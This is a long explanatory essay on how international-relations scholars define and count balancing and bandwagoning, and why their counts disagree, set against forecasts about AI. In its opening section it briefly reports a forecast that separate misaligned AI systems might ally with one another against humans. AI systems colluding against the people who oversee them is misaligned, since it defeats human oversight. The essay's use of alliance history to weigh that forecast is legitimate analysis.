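# Counting Balancing and Bandwagoning: How Studies Code Alliances, Why Their Counts Disagree, and What This Means for Forecasts about AI Systems

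## What balancing and bandwagoning are, and what it takes to count them

A state balances when it acts to check a stronger or more threatening state, by making alliances or by arming. It bandwagons when it sides with that state. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about which response is more common. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) traces the question to a speech by the Athenian orator Demosthenes.

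Whether states balance or bandwagon matters to anyone who makes foreign policy. If states balance by drawing together against an expanding power, conquest tends to defeat itself, and a great power (one of the strongest few states in its system) can leave most distant places alone. If they bandwagon by drifting towards the winner, each gain brings on the next, and the same great power may have to fight for places of little value in themselves. Schweller (1994) observes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that scholars have mostly believed that states balance, and practitioners that they bandwagon. Dean Acheson, for example, warned the US cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of western Europe. Japan's leaders guessed wrong when they expected their pact with Germany and Italy to deter the United States from opposing them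 in Asia. The pact stiffened American resistance instead, as Walt (1987) recounts in *The Origins of Alliances*.

People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems have also begun to care about the answer. Some expect separate misaligned AI systems, those that pursue goals their makers did not intend and would not accept, to ally with one another against humans. The history of states offers a long record of how independent actors choose sides when no higher authority governs them, but how far that record supports the forecast depends on what studies counted as balancing or bandwagoning.

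### Waltz: balancing against power

The modern debate starts from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz begins with anarchy, which in this field means that no government or other authority stands above states, not that there is chaos. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion 2024), an explainer for a think tank that favours a smaller US military role abroad, explains that each state has to see to its own security because there is no world police force and no certainty about what other states intend. This condition is usually called self-help.

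Waltz writes that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever the order is anarchic and the units in it wish to survive. He requires only these two conditions, so the units can have any form of government, and their leaders need not want a balance.

*Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt 1988) quotes Waltz's argument that secondary states, when free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side endangers them. Their help is worth more on the weaker side, and they are safer, provided the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attacker. A state that cared most about gaining power would join the stronger side. Waltz thinks states care first about keeping their position, so "balancing, not bandwagoning, is the behavior induced by the system".

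The qualifications in Waltz's argument matter when testing it. A small state next to a much stronger one, with no coalition within reach, has little freedom to choose, so a coder (the scholar who sorts cases into categories) who counts its submission as evidence against Waltz has arguably misread him.

The word "bandwagoning" comes from domestic politics, and Waltz credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with the term. Waltz argues that politicians who lose a contest for their party's leadership can climb aboard the winner's bandwagon at little risk, since the winner will not destroy them, whereas a state that helps another to supremacy has no such assurance.

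Schweller reads Waltz's definition of bandwagoning as joining the stronger coalition. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, reads it as allying with the strongest power, the one capable of establishing hegemony. The two readings usually agree, but they give different answers when the strongest single state leads the weaker coalition, as Germany roughly did in 1914. Germany was the largest industrial power on the European continent, but by the figures Walt cites, Germany and Austria-Hungary together had 19.2% of world industrial production, against 27.9% for Britain, France and Russia. When the Ottoman Empire allied with Germany that August, it was therefore bandwagoning by Vasquez's reading and balancing by Schweller's.

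### Walt: balancing against threat

Stephen Walt (not Waltz) kept the two words but changed what they refer to. In his 1987 book, balancing is "allying with others against the prevailing threat", and bandwagoning is "alignment with the source of danger". In Walt's account, how threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, its offensive capability, and how aggressive its intentions appear. He tested the idea mainly on the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and concluded that balancing was "far more common than bandwagoning", though these states balanced against threats rather than against power as such.

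Choosing Walt's definition over Waltz's can reverse how an alliance is coded, as Belgium's alliance with the United States in 1950 shows. Walt puts the American share of gross world product at about 40% and the Soviet share at 13.5%, and adds that the United States was far superior at sea and in the air and had a clear advantage in deliverable atomic weapons. Belgium was bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, because it had joined the strongest power, but balancing by Walt's, because it had joined others against the nearer and more menacing state. If Belgium had allied with the Soviet Union instead, it would have been balancing by Waltz's definition and bandwagoning by Walt's.

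The same problem arises with the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which tied eleven states to the United States. A coder who applied the power definition mechanically could count eleven cases of bandwagoning, while one who followed Walt would count eleven of balancing. The problem also arises with the coalitions of the two world wars. Once the United States had replaced Russia in the alliance against Germany and Austria-Hungary, that alliance held 51.7% of world industrial production. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent roughly four and a half times as much on defence as Germany. Measured by resources alone, states that joined these coalitions late were joining the stronger side. Walt's explanation is that Germany, although weaker in the end, had made itself more dangerous.

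A defender of Waltz could fairly reply that the Belgian result depends on how the coder measures power. McCallion notes that a state's ability to project power falls with distance, and that the Soviet Union could bring more troops to bear in Europe than the United States could. If power is measured by the number of soldiers within reach of Brussels, the Soviet Union was the stronger power, and Belgium's alliance with the United States counts as balancing by either definition. But this measure of power includes proximity, which is one of the factors Walt added to power to define threat.

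Threat is harder to measure than shares of world output, which are published, because the coder must judge what governments believed at the time about other states' intentions. If the coder infers those beliefs from whom the governments allied against, every alliance automatically counts as balancing. The evidence of threat has to come from somewhere else, such as diplomatic papers that predate the alliance.

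In later work that Schweller quotes, Walt added that a vulnerable state that bandwagons makes lopsided concessions to the dominant state, accepts a subordinate role, and shows that it is willing to support or tolerate its new ally's illegitimate acts. A coder can look for such concessions in the terms of a bargain. But this description also makes bandwagoning harder to find, since a state that joins a menacing neighbour on good terms may no longer qualify. Schweller rejects the restriction to threatened states and also counts siding with the stronger party for gain as bandwagoning.

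### The other things states do

Most studies count alliances because an alliance leaves a document behind. But McCallion divides balancing into external and internal kinds. External balancing works through alliances and through attempts to keep rivals from allying with each other. Internal balancing, which a count of treaties misses, means that a state builds up its own forces from its own wealth, technology and population. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other mainly by arming, because no third state was big enough to change the balance of power between them.

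Some states neither resist a threat nor join it but hide, which means avoiding it through neutrality, withdrawal or keeping quiet. The historian Paul Schroeder gave hiding a prominent place in his account of three centuries of European politics. In Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), *History vs. Neo-realism*, an exchange of letters about that account, his two critics accept hiding as a way of handling an external threat, typically for the weakest states. The letters also include a case that is hard to code. During a crisis in the German Reich in 1785, some of the smallest states could not stop Prussia or Austria by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own. Coders could disagree about whether these states were forming a small balancing coalition or had given up on power politics and turned to rules.

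Buck-passing means leaving other states to stop a threat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for it: a state may want to avoid unnecessary burdens, or it may expect to come out stronger if it stands aside while its rivals weaken each other. They take their example, the 1930s, from Waltz. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was the occasion for Britain to take the lead. They contrast this with the chain-ganging of 1914, when states had bound themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless partner could pull the rest into war. A list of alliances makes chain-ganging look like very vigorous balancing and often doesn't show buck-passing at all.

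Hiders and buck-passers may behave identically for years. They differ in whether they expect another state to do the balancing, which a treaty list doesn't record. Even a signed agreement can leave a state's motive unclear. Schweller asks whether Stalin, in the German-Soviet pact of August 1939, was bandwagoning to turn an attack elsewhere or passing the job of balancing to France and Britain. He suspects that the two aims were the same.

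Fiammenghi collects further labels from the literature, including hedging, binding, tethering and distancing. Chong, in *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance*, questions whether balancing and bandwagoning should be treated as the main or only approaches to a state's security. Counting other responses changes the percentage of states that balance or bandwagon. Suppose ten states face a rising power, and three ally against it, two arm on their own, two ally with it, two hide and one passes the buck.

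| What the coder counts as balancing | Set against | Share that balance |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances against the rising power | All alliances, for or against (5) | 60% |
| Alliances against it, and arming | All who took a side or armed (7) | 71% |
| Alliances against the rising power | All ten states | 30% |
| Alliances against it, and arming | All ten states | 50% |

In this invented case, one scholar can report that most states balance, and another that fewer than a third do, even though nobody has made an error or disputes any fact about the ten states.

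### Five choices behind every count

Any figure for how often states balance rests on five decisions. Authors do not always announce them, and some make them without noticing.

1. The definition. The coder has to decide whether balancing is against power or against threat, whether arming counts, and whether bandwagoning includes joining the stronger side for profit.

2. The test of failure. Somebody has to say beforehand what result would show that the balancing proposition is wrong. Fiammenghi gives an example with five states. State B is growing, A moves against it, and C, D and E do nothing. If the proposition is about behaviour, only one state in four balanced and it has failed. If it is about outcomes, and A's effort was enough to restore a rough balance, it has held. Fiammenghi finds support for both readings in Waltz's own book. Vasquez complains that balancing against power, balancing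 against threat and bandwagoning can now each pass as support for realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by power and insecurity.

3. The cases and the denominator. The coder chooses which states and years to examine, and whether to include the occasions on which a state could have balanced and did not. Those occasions, together with the cases of balancing, make up the denominator. Walt's Middle Eastern states all faced external threats throughout the period he studied, as Schweller points out, so his results cannot show what unthreatened states do. Schroeder, who looked at Europe over three hundred years, concluded that balancing was not the usual response.

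4. The source of alliance data. A coder can rely on formal treaties or look for looser alignments as well. The Baghdad Pact of the 1950s linked Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Pakistan and Britain, with the United States as an observer. A list of signatories leaves out the United States, the strongest state involved. The two standard datasets, from the Correlates of War project and the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project, also record different things about the treaties they include.

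5. The rule for turning treaties into codes. A treaty names its members, but it need not name the state they fear. The coder therefore needs a rule for identifying the target, and another for the unit of analysis, the thing that gets counted. The Baghdad Pact could go into a table as one balancing alliance against the Soviet Union, as five decisions to balance, or as ten pairs of allied states. If a study sets it beside a two-member pact of bandwagoners, a count of alliances gives a tie at one each, a count of decisions puts balancing ahead by five to two, and a count of pairs puts it ahead by ten to one.

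## Choosing a definition: against power, against threat, for profit, or by softer means

Coders use a definition of balancing to sort cases, and the definitions in use differ a good deal in the evidence they require. A coder can rank states by power from published figures, but may need a government's secret treaties to show that it joined a war out of greed.

### Against power

Under Waltz's rule, a state balances when it sides with the weaker coalition, so coding a case requires only a measure of power and a record of who sided with whom. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, applies a very pure version of this rule. He ranks states by military strength, especially on land, and leaves out their intentions because he thinks no state can read another's with confidence. He studies three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, each with exactly three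 great powers, and concludes that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest.

He also gives an arithmetical reason to expect this result. Suppose A has nine points of power, B has six and C has three, and the winners of a war divide the loser's points. If C helps A to destroy B, A ends with thirteen points and C with five. If C helps B to defeat A, B ends with twelve and C with six. C's position is worrying either way, but C has more points and faces a smaller gap if it sides against A, the strongest.

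However, this arithmetic holds only if C's side wins. B and C together have nine points, the same as A, so they would fight at even odds. A and C together would have twice as many points as B. A ruler of C who wanted a small, fairly safe gain could sensibly join A. Under the power rule, a coder would record that choice as bandwagoning but would have nowhere to record the reason for it.

The rule's great advantage is that it works where diplomatic papers are lost, as most are for the third century, but it doesn't use the papers where they survive.

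### Against threat

Under Walt's rule, a coder must establish that a state faced a serious threat before looking at what it did. Schweller points out that a state that faced no such threat can then neither balance nor bandwagon, whatever alliances it signs.

The choice of definition can settle a result in advance. In a 1992 study of small states, which Schweller discusses, Eric Labs concluded that bandwagoning was their last choice. But Labs defined bandwagoning as giving in to threats and excluded states that joined a conqueror to share the spoils. The comparison therefore left out unthreatened small states with a claim on a neighbour's land, which had the most to gain from joining.

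The threat rule also has no code for a state caught between two coalitions that are about equally dangerous. Schweller's example comes from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The Italians were not particularly fond of either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs and wanted to be on the winning side. When the Austrian army beat the French at Chiari, they went over to Austria. This was bandwagoning under the power rule, but neither balancing nor bandwagoning under the threat rule, because there was no single prevailing threat for them to oppose or join.

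Walt did not keep strictly to his own definition. He named a share of the spoils as one motive for bandwagoning, citing Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 and the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945. Schweller replies that neither government acted mainly for security against the side it joined. A coder who applied Walt's definition exactly would therefore have to exclude both examples.

### For profit

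Schweller distinguishes the two behaviours by their aims. A balancing state is trying to keep what it already has, and will spend money or lose lives to do so. A bandwagoning state expects to gain something, usually at little expense or loss. So only balancing requires a threat. Schweller also argues that the opposite of balancing is the aggression that provokes it, not bandwagoning.

He turns this into a scale. Let x be the cost a state will bear to gain what it wants, and y the cost it will bear to defend what it has. The state's interest is x − y. States with a negative score are satisfied with the existing order, and states with a positive score are revisionist, meaning that they want to change it. Schweller names four animals along the scale:

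- Lions will pay heavily to defend what they have and little to extend it. They balance or pass the buck.
- Lambs will pay little for either purpose. They appease, keep their distance or follow the crowd.
- Jackals will pay a high price to keep their possessions and a higher one to add to them, but they avoid large risks, so they trail a stronger state and feed on its conquests.
- Wolves, such as Hitler's Germany, will gamble their survival on expansion. They do not join a bandwagon because they are the bandwagon.

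The scale can give very different states the same score. Suppose we rate how much a state would sacrifice to gain more and how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. A state rated 2 and 3 scores −1, and so does a state rated 8 and 9. The first is a lamb, while the second would fight hard for either purpose. A coder would have to record both numbers, and Schweller offers no procedure for measuring either.

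Schweller's types of bandwagoning are easier to apply. In jackal bandwagoning, a state joins an expanding power for a share of the gains. Hungary received a strip of southern Slovakia after the Munich agreement of 1938 and the rest of Ruthenia the following March, and it aligned its foreign policy with Germany's. In piling on, a state joins once the outcome is clear. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, because the Allies had decided to admit to the founding conference of the United Nations only countries that had done so by 1 March. In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, a state joins the side that seems to represent the future, as Japan did after Germany's victories in May 1940, when the catchphrase in Tokyo was "Don't miss the bus". In the domino effect, his last type, an outside event starts a chain in which each state's move makes the next state more likely to follow.

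His review of European history includes many cases. In November 1500 Ferdinand of Aragon made a secret treaty with Louis XII of France to seize the kingdom of Naples from its king. Eight years later France, Spain and Austria joined forces to divide the territories of Venice. Louis XIV won support on a larger scale by offering money and territory. In 1668 the Austrian emperor, Leopold I, secretly agreed with him to partition the Spanish empire. In 1670 Charles II of England promised to join an attack on the Dutch in return for £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary, and Sweden joined the French side in 1672.

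These treaties are unusually good evidence of motive because the promised gains are written into them. Motives are less clear in other cases. Schweller himself thinks that Romania joined the Axis for protection against Russia, Hungary and Bulgaria, and he accepts that what Stalin gained from Hitler's wars also strengthened him against Hitler. A coder who required profit to be the only motive would exclude both cases, but one who accepted any gain would include almost every alliance with a strong state, since few governments ally for nothing.

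Schweller's definition raises the count of bandwagoning by adding states that Walt left out because nobody was threatening them, and by reclassifying some states that Walt would count as balancing. For example, Schweller classes the coalition against Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991 as piling on, a form of bandwagoning, because it was overwhelmingly superior. Under Walt's rule, a neighbour of Iraq that joined the coalition out of fear was balancing. Reclassifying one such state takes one from balancing and adds one to bandwagoning, so the gap between the two counts changes by two.

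Schweller has shown that bandwagoning for profit happens, and that Walt's method could not have found it. His evidence doesn't show how common it is, because he collected examples without counting the states that turned down similar bargains. Walt could fairly answer that he only asked what threatened states do, and Schweller more or less concedes this when he calls Walt's theory a theory of responses to threats. But a government deciding whether to defend a distant ally also needs to know how many unthreatened states would join its rival if the rival started winning.

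### Threats at home

Walt and Schweller both look at dangers to the state. In his work on the Third World, which Schweller summarises, Steven David looks at dangers to the leader instead. A ruler with a weak hold on power may have more to fear from a coup or a rebellion than from any foreign army. David calls the result omnibalancing, in which leaders balance against both internal and external threats and appease lesser enemies to concentrate on the greatest one.

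Suppose a superpower is arming rebels against a president, and the president allies with that superpower so that it will abandon them. A coder who looks only at foreign threats would call this bandwagoning, because the state is giving in to the source of danger, but David would say the leader is balancing against the rebels. He classes Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union, both in the 1970s, as omnibalancing, because neither government appeased its primary threat.

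To apply this rule, a coder must rank all the dangers a leader faced, including plots that the leader had good reason to keep secret. That is hard to do for one country and harder for fifty. Schweller doubts that the idea overturns Walt's theory, since a leader who appeases a lesser enemy to hold off a greater one is still resisting the most dangerous threat. He may be right about the theory, but in a count of foreign alliances, the rule still changes whether the president's treaty is coded as balancing or bandwagoning.

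### Soft balancing

By the early 2000s, the United States was an awkward case for scholars who expected states to balance against power. It accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending in 2004–05, and no coalition had formed against it. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that the other major powers had mostly given up hard balancing (arms build-ups and countervailing alliances) because they did not fear that the United States would conquer them. They did worry about its readiness to intervene in other countries, and they resisted by softer means.

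Paul calls this soft balancing, by which he means forming limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, with an implicit threat of stronger action. The Security Council veto is central to his account because it lets a state deny legitimacy to a war it cannot stop. He expects soft balancing when the leading state's behaviour worries the other major powers but does not endanger their sovereignty, when they depend on that state for goods such as trade and security, and when it cannot easily retaliate. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, likewise uses the term to include institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements used to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He warned that more soft balancing could create a basis for hard balancing.

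In the leading example, France, Germany, Russia and China refused at the United Nations in 2003 to authorise the American-led invasion of Iraq. No list of alliances includes this episode, but a coder who accepts Pape's or Paul's definition can count all four major powers as balancing.

Critics replied in the same journal issue. According to *Soft balancing in the regions* (Paul, He and Wivel, 2025), Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that much of what was called soft balancing was typical diplomatic friction, which had occurred before the United States became the sole superpower. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) lists what American allies did in the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. France left NATO's military command and bought gold from the US Treasury to undermine the monetary system. The main European allies would not help in Vietnam. Germany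 and Japan resisted American pressure over their currencies. These countries were clearly on the American side in the Cold War, but a coder who applied the soft-balancing label to their behaviour would have found the closest allies of the United States balancing against it year after year.

Brooks and Wohlforth count an act as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, and could reasonably expect it to improve the state's security. They name four other reasons for obstructing the United States: money, security problems in the state's own region, honest disagreement over a policy (including the wish to bargain over it), and votes at home. To distinguish these from balancing, they ask whether the act had a real prospect of constraining American power, and whether the government was willing to sacrifice other goals for it. Speeches are weak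 evidence of balancing, since a leader with any of the four motives may find it useful to talk about a multipolar world.

They then examine the cases that proponents of soft balancing cited most often. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but it had no mutual defence clause, and neither country accepted serious harm to its relations with Washington. They argue that Russia sold arms to China and India mainly to keep its collapsing defence industry going. In Iraq, Russia had a development contract worth some $12 billion and about $8 billion in unpaid Iraqi debt to protect, and it joined the opposition to the war only once France and Germany were leading it.

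France is the hardest of their cases because its leaders openly linked their position to a preference for a multipolar world. But France had first agreed to a resolution threatening Iraq with "serious consequences", readied its aircraft carrier, and held staff talks on sending perhaps 15,000 troops. When it learned in January 2003 that the United States would invade anyway, it offered to voice disapproval but otherwise stand aside if the United States did not seek a second resolution. The public fight followed because Tony Blair needed that resolution for domestic reasons. If France had been determined to check American power, it would hardly have begun by making it easier for the United States to use that power on a large scale.

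Paul's other main case, the Kosovo war of 1999, has a similar weakness. Russia and China kept the Security Council from approving NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO. Paul reports a fear that the United States would be free to interfere abroad. But he also reports that Russia was worried about Chechnya and Yeltsin's standing at home, and that China had its own separatists in mind. These concerns look very much like the regional and domestic motives on Brooks and Wohlforth's list, and a coder would have to decide how much each motive mattered.

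Their test is strict, however. Soft balancing is supposed to involve little sacrifice, so a rule that requires sacrifice will reject many real cases along with the false ones. Scholars do not usually apply such a test to military alliances. A state might sign a defence pact to win votes or get subsidies, and most coders would count the pact as balancing without checking the state's motive.

### The reply, twenty years on

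Paul and colleagues answer that soft balancing differs from everyday friction because it is a concerted effort, through institutions or economic pressure, to weaken a threatening policy and deny it legitimacy. They adopt a definition from Paul's 2018 book *Restraining Great Powers*, which covers international institutions, informal ententes and economic sanctions when states use them to restrain another state's power or aggressive policies. States must do so "deliberately and consistently", and for a period of time. Sanctions that a strong state imposes on a weak one merely to punish it do not count as soft balancing.

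This is an improvement because a coder can check whether a state voted the same way on ten occasions or only once, and whether it coordinated with others. But Paul and colleagues do not say how many occasions are enough, and the word "deliberately" again requires coders to judge motive. They also concede that the first generation of scholars defined the term too loosely and that many later ones took it for granted without properly defining or measuring it.

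The best argument for keeping the concept of soft balancing is that studies would miss a good deal of resistance without it. In *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, Friedman and Long apply the concept to Latin American opposition to US intervention between 1898 and 1936. The Latin American states could not match the United States militarily, so they pressed for new international norms against military intervention. Friedman and Long credit them with a change in US policy that lasted into the 1950s. A coder who looked only for military pacts against the United States would have missed this resistance.

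Kai He instead distinguishes positive balancing, in which a state strengthens itself, from negative balancing, in which it undermines its rival's power. He expects more positive balancing as the perceived threat rises. A coder can report the two separately, as with hard and soft balancing, and let readers decide whether to combine them. Li (2024), in a Duke University thesis on how Asia-Pacific states have responded to China's rise, also considers both hard and soft strategies.

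### Hedging and underbalancing

Many of those Asia-Pacific states are hedging, which usually means keeping useful ties with two rivals to avoid relying entirely on either. A hedging state may hold military exercises with one and sign a trade agreement with the other. A coder who records each act separately counts the state as both balancing and bandwagoning in the same year, while a coder who must give it a single label has to decide which acts matter more.

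Some scholars count hedging as balancing. Paul and colleagues cite Renato Cruz de Castro's study of the Philippines under President Duterte (2016–2022), which describes the government as soft balancing against China. The evidence includes a security partnership with Japan and a push for a code of conduct in the South China Sea, which fit that description well enough. But it also includes "hedging on its alliance with the U.S.", and it is hard to see how hesitating over an alliance with China's chief rival restrains China.

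In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), Schweller gave the name "underbalancing" to a state's failure to notice a real danger, to respond to it, or to respond strongly enough. He explained this largely by divisions within governments and societies. A coder who uses the term must decide how much balancing would have been enough, and from what date. Robert Kaufman and Walt had already disagreed about this for the 1930s. Kaufman held that Hitler gave ample warning and that the democracies were slow to act on it. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Britain therefore underbalanced for years if the coder dates the threat from Hitler's early years in power, but balanced promptly if the coder dates it from March 1939.

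### Concept stretching

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described the general difficulty in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). The fewer properties a scholar requires for a concept to apply, the more cases qualify, and the less anyone can conclude about a case from its label. Sartori objected to concept stretching, in which scholars apply a word to new cases without admitting that it has become less informative. He had no objection to dropping a property openly and accepting that loss.

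We can reasonably expect a state that has signed a defence pact against a rival to be prepared to fight, or at least to face consequences if it breaks its word. A vote at the United Nations gives no reason to expect either. Brooks and Wohlforth similarly argue that soft balancing, cut off from balance-of-power theory, becomes "a portentous-sounding term to describe conventional policy disputes". Pape's warning that soft balancing could lead to hard balancing depends on the link to that theory, which Brooks and Wohlforth deny.

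Recent studies use the term even more broadly. Among the studies that Paul and colleagues introduce, Anders Wivel treats soft balancing as a "governance model" for the European Union, whose members bind one another through shared rules. Oya Dursun-Özkanca counts even "cheap-talk" diplomacy among the soft-balancing strategies of central Asian states, and finds that great powers use soft balancing to establish or maintain spheres of influence. Balancing originally meant resisting that sort of expansion. Under this broader usage, a coder could count both Russia's effort to dominate its neighbours and their effort to stop it as balancing.

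Schweller's own terms have the same problem in marginal cases. He openly drops the requirement of a threat, which Sartori would allow. But he also describes the decolonisation of the 1950s and 1960s as a wave of bandwagoning, and a colony that becomes independent has not obviously sided with anyone. Although he is right that each success encouraged the next, that describes how change spreads, which doesn't help a coder count how states choose sides.

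### Six behaviours under four definitions

An invented case shows how much the choice of definition matters. State A is the strongest state and the only serious threat to its neighbours. Six other states each respond differently. The one that joins A's war wants territory and was never in danger from A.

A few of the codes are open to argument. Walt's wording covers only alliances, so the arms build-up isn't counted in his column. Neutrality counts as balancing in the last column because Pape's tools, as Friedman and Long quote them, include strict interpretations of neutrality, such as closing one's airspace to A's forces. A non-aggression pact only promises not to fight A, so it adds nothing to A's coalition and isn't bandwagoning by Waltz's rule. Walt's rule includes it as a way of appeasing the threat. Schweller's column also includes the pact, because he lists Hitler's pacts with Poland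 and Russia as examples of states drawn to a rising power. Pape and Paul redefine only balancing, so the last column uses Waltz's rule for bandwagoning. If the veto and the neutrality failed Brooks and Wohlforth's test, that column would fall to two against one, the same as Waltz's.

| Response to state A | Against power (Waltz) | Against threat (Walt) | For profit (Schweller) | Hard or soft (Pape and Paul) |
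|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a defence pact against A | Balancing | Balancing | Balancing | Balancing |
| Builds up its own arms | Balancing | Neither | Balancing | Balancing |
| Vetoes A's war at the United Nations | Neither | Neither | Neither | Balancing |
| Declares strict neutrality | Neither | Neither | Neither | Balancing |
| Joins A's winning war for territory | Bandwagoning | Neither | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning |
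| Signs a non-aggression pact with A | Neither | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning | Neither |
| **Balancing : bandwagoning** | **2 : 1** | **1 : 1** | **2 : 2** | **4 : 1** |

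## Saying in advance what would count as failure: Vasquez's critique and the replies

Defining balancing does not settle what would count as evidence against the balancing proposition. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, the political scientist John Vasquez (1997) argued that the scholars who tested the proposition had failed to specify this in advance. He said they had revised the theory after each awkward finding, until almost anything a state did could count as support for realism. Waltz, Walt, Schweller, Christensen and Snyder, and Elman and Elman all replied in the same issue of the journal.

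### Lakatos's test

Vasquez took his standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who was responding to Karl Popper. Popper wanted scientists to look for evidence that would falsify their theories. Lakatos pointed out in 1970 that scientists can save any theory from such evidence by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term, and that they are sometimes right to do so. He therefore asked which of these changes scientists should allow, and he judged a series of related theories rather than one theory at a time.

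A revised theory must predict something new, beyond the awkward finding that prompted the revision, and at least some of its new predictions must turn out to be true. Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if its revisions met both conditions, and degenerating if they did not.

Astronomy has a good example of each. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted from Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which seemed just as reasonable at the time, but nobody ever found it.

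The demand for something new arises because a scholar who changes a theory to fit a finding already knows that the new version fits it, so that finding can't also be used to test the new version.

### Four signs of degeneration

No one had turned Lakatos's idea into a measure that scholars of international relations could apply, so Vasquez listed four signs that a research program is degenerating:

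1. The revisions mainly introduce new concepts or wording that explain away contrary evidence.
2. They point to no unexpected facts apart from that evidence.
3. They contain no new propositions that have passed a test.
4. After several revisions, the theories contradict one another, which makes it much more likely that at least one of them will pass.

The fourth sign matters most to anyone who counts cases. Suppose four versions of a theory each have a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If one version holds that most states balance and another that most do not, one of them is practically certain to pass. Vasquez compares this to a "Heads, I win; tails, you lose" bet.

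Earlier writers had argued over whether a balance of power keeps the peace. Waltz dropped the claim that it does, required only that states try to balance, and explained their behaviour by anarchy. Vasquez began by granting that this revision looked progressive, because it offered a new explanation and a fairly clear prediction. But he thought it would prove progressive only if states did in fact balance.

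### Balance of threat

Walt found that states balanced against threat rather than power, and that many had sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War. Vasquez thinks this falsifies Waltz's theory. Waltz and earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau held that a very powerful state is dangerous whatever it currently intends, because nobody can be sure how it will use its power later.

Walt called his theory a refinement of balance-of-power theory. Vasquez objects that the shared word "balance" hides how badly Walt's finding fits Waltz's theory, and he sees all four signs of degeneration in the revision. The eleven states that allied with the United States in 1949 would have counted against realism before Walt wrote, but afterwards they counted in its favour, as would eleven states that had balanced against American power.

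Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, answered that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for degeneration and had overlooked much of the relevant work. According to Vasquez's later book *The Power of Power Politics*, which expands the article, Walt also said that his studies had produced new facts, for example that the states of eastern Europe failed to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez responded that no failure to balance against power can be a new fact for Walt's theory, because Walt introduced it to explain such failures.

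That seems too strict. Walt had relied mainly on Middle Eastern cases from later decades, and the governments of eastern Europe could have behaved in ways that didn't fit his theory. A new set of cases can test a theory even if the question is the same, provided the coder establishes who threatened whom before looking at the alliances. Vasquez's objection is stronger for the Middle Eastern cases, to the extent that Walt used them both to develop his theory and to support it.

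Walt also complained that Vasquez could not call balance of threat both a devastating challenge to Waltz's theory and a mere relabelling of it. Vasquez replied that the evidence damages Waltz's theory, while the label makes the damage harder to see.

Vasquez's book adds a single study that used both versions. Michael Mastanduno examined American policy after the Cold War and concluded that balance-of-threat theory better explained its security policy. He also found that the United States sought an economic advantage over its competitors, which he took as support for balance-of-power theory. Vasquez replies that a government might seek economic advantage for many reasons, including pressure from business, and that doing so need not check anyone's power. He credits Mastanduno with admitting that the lack of balancing against the United States was a serious puzzle, and that the longer it lasted,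 the more realists would have to reconsider their logic.

### Balance of interests

Waltz and Walt both expected balancing to be more common than bandwagoning. Vasquez asks what would happen if someone found the opposite. Realists could accept that they were wrong, or they could build another version of realism on the finding.

Vasquez believes Schweller did the second. Schweller argued that dissatisfied states often join the stronger side for gain. He presented his theory as closer to traditional realism than Waltz's, since traditional realists thought states wanted more power, not just security. Realists could now count balancing as support for Waltz or Walt and bandwagoning as support for Schweller. Vasquez notes that Morgenthau would have regarded widespread bandwagoning as a failure of prudent policy, so it is odd for realism to claim it as a success.

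Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, replied that he was refining Waltz's proposition, not refuting it. Historically, states have both balanced and bandwagoned, so the useful question is when they do each. He and others had added facts about individual states to turn Waltz's theory of the international system into a theory of foreign policy.

Part of the dispute was about how common Schweller had said bandwagoning was. In the 1997 article, Vasquez described Schweller as arguing that European states "mostly bandwagon". Schweller objected that he had found bandwagoning to be more common than scholars expected, and had not claimed to falsify the view that balancing predominates. In the book, Vasquez replaced "mostly" with "frequently". The difference is large, because bandwagoning could be four times as common as scholars expected, at one state in five instead of one in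 twenty, and still be much rarer than balancing.

Schweller's narrower claim is also easier to test. Vasquez reports that Schweller limited it to great powers that are dissatisfied with the existing order and face no threat. Italy and Japan in the Second World War fit that description. Vasquez objects that other states on Schweller's list do not, such as the Soviet Union in 1939, which had good reason to fear Germany. If he is right, the German-Soviet pact is evidence against Waltz but not for Schweller.

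### Buck-passing and chain-ganging

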